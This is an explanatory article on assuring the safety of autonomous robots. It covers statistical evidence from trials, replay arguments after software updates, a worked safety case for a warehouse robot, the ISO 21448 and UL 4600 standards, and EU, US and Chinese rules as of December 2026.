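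A staged release mainly catches new faults that occur often. If five robots run the new software for 100 hours each, a fault that occurs once per 1,000 hours has a 39% chance of appearing. With 50 robots, the chance rises to 99%. A fault that occurs once per million hours would almost certainly not appear in either stage, so the team also has to search for rare faults in simulation and staged trials.

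### What a software change does to earlier evidence

A change to one part of the software can make an unchanged part dangerous, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. A new program may also use so much computing time that commands from the existing braking software arrive late. But if teams restarted the count of collision-free hours after every update, they could never both improve a robot and show that it rarely fails, so they need a way to justify keeping some of the evidence from earlier versions.

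One way is to replay recorded drives through both versions and count the situations in which their commands differ. Wherever the commands and their timing are identical, the outcome is too. If the old version has λ₁ collisions per hour, the collision rate of the new one, λ₂, satisfies

λ₂ ≤ λ₁ + δ·p

where δ is the number of situations per hour in which the versions act differently and p is the probability that the new version has a collision in such a situation.

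Suppose the old version ran for 3 million hours without a collision, which puts λ₁ below one per million hours. If the versions differ once every 100 hours, p must be below 1 in 10,000 to add less than one collision per million hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 30,000 collision-free trials of situations where the versions differ. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90%.) If engineers retrain the whole network and the versions differ once an hour, they need 3 million such trials. Small changes therefore take far fewer trials to justify than large ones.

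Once the new commands differ from the recorded ones, replay can't show what would happen next, because the people in the recording were reacting to what the robot originally did. Engineers have to continue from that moment in simulation or on a test site. Replay also can't show how the commands would differ in conditions that nobody recorded.

Changes to hardware affect different evidence from changes to software:

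| Earlier evidence | After a new planner | After fitting a heavier arm |
|---|---|---|
| Braking tests | Keep, if top speed and load stay the same | Repeat |
| Sensor tests | Keep, if the sensors and their software stay the same | Repeat wherever the arm blocks the view |
| Proof for the safety filter | Keep, if the filter runs separately and its assumptions still hold | Redo with the new weight and tipping limits |
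| Collision-free hours | Keep only with a replay argument | Keep only as weak support |
| Rate of calls for help | Measure again | Measure again |

### A safety case for a warehouse robot with an arm

A safety case, the structured argument that a robot is acceptably safe, starts with a claim that someone could show to be false. For this robot, the claim might be:

*In this warehouse, on floors that allow braking at 1 m/s² or more, among trained staff on foot and at up to 1 m/s, the robot hits a person less than once per million operating hours. The arm stays folded whenever the base moves.*

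With a reaction time of 0.3 s, a robot at 1 m/s needs 2.6 m to stop before it meets someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The sensors therefore have to detect people at 3 m, which leaves a small margin. The main claim depends on four narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: the robot detects people within 3 m, including when it carries a box | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, some with wet or dirty sensors | Postures and clothing that nobody staged |
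| Planning: every plan ends in a stop that the robot can carry out | A check in every planning cycle and a search for failures in simulation | Objects missing from the simulator |
| Control: a separate safety filter brakes in time if the planner doesn't | A proof that assumes 1 m/s² of braking, and measurements at every stop | A floor that someone mopped since the last stop |
| Fallback: after a fault, the robot stops and keeps hold of its load | 3,000 staged faults without a failure | Two faults at once, or a hand caught in the gripper |

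The numbers do not yet support the main claim, although each row looks reasonable. Suppose the robot has to brake for a person once an hour. The 3,000 staged encounters show only that it fails to brake for fewer than one person in 1,000. If people never stepped aside, a robot that passed this test could still hit 1,000 people in a million hours.

The team could install gates and one-way aisles so that the robot needs to brake for someone only once every 400 hours. It could also stage 30,000 encounters, which would take about 83 hours at one every ten seconds. If the robot missed nobody in these tests, its miss rate would be below one in 10,000, and misses would cause at most 0.25 collisions per million hours.

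For the fallback, suppose a fault occurs once per 1,000 hours, the fallback fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and someone is close enough to be hit 10% of the time. This gives 0.1 collisions per million hours. Planning and control must then stay below the remaining 0.65. The evidence for them is a search and a proof, and neither gives a failure rate in service, so the team should state openly that this part is a judgement. It could treat people's ability to step aside as extra margin and leave it out of the calculation.

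According to the calculation, spending money on gates and a mannequin on a rail would strengthen this case far more than spending it on another month of uneventful driving by a few prototypes.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no component is faulty. The pallet forks are an example, because the scanner, camera and brakes all worked as their makers intended. The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from the known hazardous situations, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to keep watching for new hazards after release. Low objects behind a load were an unknown hazard until the collision was reconstructed, and the new camera should make most of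 them harmless.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires the maker of an autonomous product to produce a safety case. It lists topics that the case has to address, such as sensing, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby, but it doesn't set a failure rate or prescribe a particular test. It also requires independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show during service whether the assumptions in the case still hold.

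For the warehouse robot, one indicator could be how often it brakes for a person. If this happens once every 400 hours, as assumed, a fleet working 200,000 hours a year should brake for people about 42 times a month. Chance alone would push the count above 55 in only about one month in 50. If the robots brake for people 90 times in a month, perhaps because staff are propping the gates open, the case no longer supports its claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

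Both standards were written mainly for road vehicles. A robot maker can use their methods, but they don't replace the standards for driverless trucks and robot arms.

### When the conclusion comes first

A company usually writes its safety case after spending years on a product it wants to sell. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends looking for ways it could be unsafe.

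The Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, is the best-known example. In 2006 one caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. Many of those involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft flown for decades was safe.

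Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct this bias. That works only if the reviewers see the raw data, have time to run their own tests and can delay the launch. A reviewer whose next contract depends on the maker may hesitate to delay a launch. A buyer can ask for the reviewer's list of objections and what the maker did about each one, and an empty list for a new robot suggests the review was weak.

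A second reply is for the maker to write down predictions before deployment and check them in service. Collisions with people are too rare to test a prediction in a small fleet. If the maker predicted one collision per million hours and the true rate were five, a fleet working 200,000 hours a year would still have a 37% chance of a year without a collision. Late detections, hard stops and calls for help are frequent enough to reveal a mistake within weeks. The maker should also decide in advance what it will do if a prediction fails, such as halving the speed limit, because after launch it will be easy to find a reason to wait for more data.

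A safety case lets people inspect judgements that a robot's maker would make anyway. It is therefore worth requiring, provided that someone outside the project tries to refute it and its predictions can lead to restrictions.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), apply from 20 January 2027. They cover the warehouse robot but not road vehicles or aircraft, except for machinery mounted on them. Depending on the risk assessment, autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and other obstacles, or both. Self-propelled machines must brake safely under all the load, speed, ground and slope conditions that the maker allows, so a maker that permits wet floors must design for them.

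The regulation also helps with the correction cycle. Machines must be able to identify their safety-related software at any time and keep a log of installed versions for five years. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep data on its software's safety decisions for a year. However, these records exist only to show the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, so a buyer that wants access has to put this in the contract.

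Makers need a third party to assess safety functions that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. The regulation's definitions don't settle whether this includes a network that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. They define a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital, as a change that the maker did not plan, that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Many updates that undermine earlier test results will not meet this definition, so engineers need a broader rule for deciding when to retest.

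A further law, in force since 27 July 2026, changes how the EU regulates artificial intelligence in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of what the law affects. The main technical requirements for high-risk AI will come through the machinery rules instead of directly from the AI Act. The European Commission must add them through further legislation that applies by 2 August 2028, according to the text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The general safety requirements still start in January 2027.

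**Drones in the United States.** The FAA's planned Part 108 rule would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight, but it was not yet final on 3 December 2026. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline is 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text was not public when the FAA submitted it for review (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*).

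The 2025 proposal would make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this rule in January, and Ryan reports that a later government audit found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. The rule wouldn't make small drones easier for pilots to see. If an aircraft at 50 m/s and a drone at 30 m/s approach head-on and the pilot first sees the drone 300 m away, they meet in less than four seconds. Drone operators should therefore still want their drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

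Companies must still report crashes involving driverless cars in the United States. The current order took effect on 16 June 2025, according to NHTSA, and the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* request an extension of the data collection. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that the order covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was in use at any time during the 30 seconds before impact. A company must therefore report a crash even if its software handed over control just before it. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the 2025 version relaxed the rules for driver-assistance systems, so companies no longer have to report a crash involving one only because the car was towed away.

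The US government is also developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Such rules could cover mistakes that crash reports miss, such as driving into a closed lane.

**Humanoids and other balancing robots.** No finished ISO safety standard deals specifically with industrial robots that fall over without active control. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO has a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover homes, drones or freezers. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*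 reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in mid-2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

China plans mandatory standards for humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on nine projects, including mechanical and electrical safety. One would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators trace its history. The consultation concerns plans to write the standards, so makers can't yet certify robots against them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that an earlier draft guideline proposed that many by 2028. Until standards like these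 exist, humanoid buyers have to rely much more on the maker's own safety case.

### Questions for a buyer or regulator

A supplier that can't answer all of these questions may still have a good robot. The buyer can start with lower speeds, fewer people nearby and a short contract, and relax these limits as the evidence supports it.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Where may the robot work, and what does it do outside those conditions? | Measurable limits, and staged trials just beyond each one |
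| How often does it hit something, and how often does it need help? | Separate counts, with hours, tasks, sites and software versions |
| Can it stop on the worst floor at this site? | Repeated stops on that floor at full speed and full load |
| What do all its sensors miss at the same time? | Trials with glass, dark clothing, wet sensors and a load that blocks the view |
| What happens if the power fails while the arm holds something? | Staged power cuts with heavy loads and with a dummy hand in the gripper |
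| Which rare failures did the maker find, and which remain? | A list of failures and fixes, with real trials that check the simulator |
| What has changed since the tests? | A version history, a replay comparison and the repeated tests |
| How did the maker fix its last serious failure? | The reconstruction, the class of events and results on cases the engineers had not seen |
| What happens if many robots need help at once? | An exercise with the real number of staff, reporting the longest waits |
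| Who tried to show that the robot is unsafe? | The independent reviewer's objections and the maker's response to each |
| What would make the operator slow or stop the fleet? | Thresholds written before deployment, and a record of when the operator applied them |
| Who can see the data after an accident? | A contract that grants access, and a trial retrieval from a working robot |
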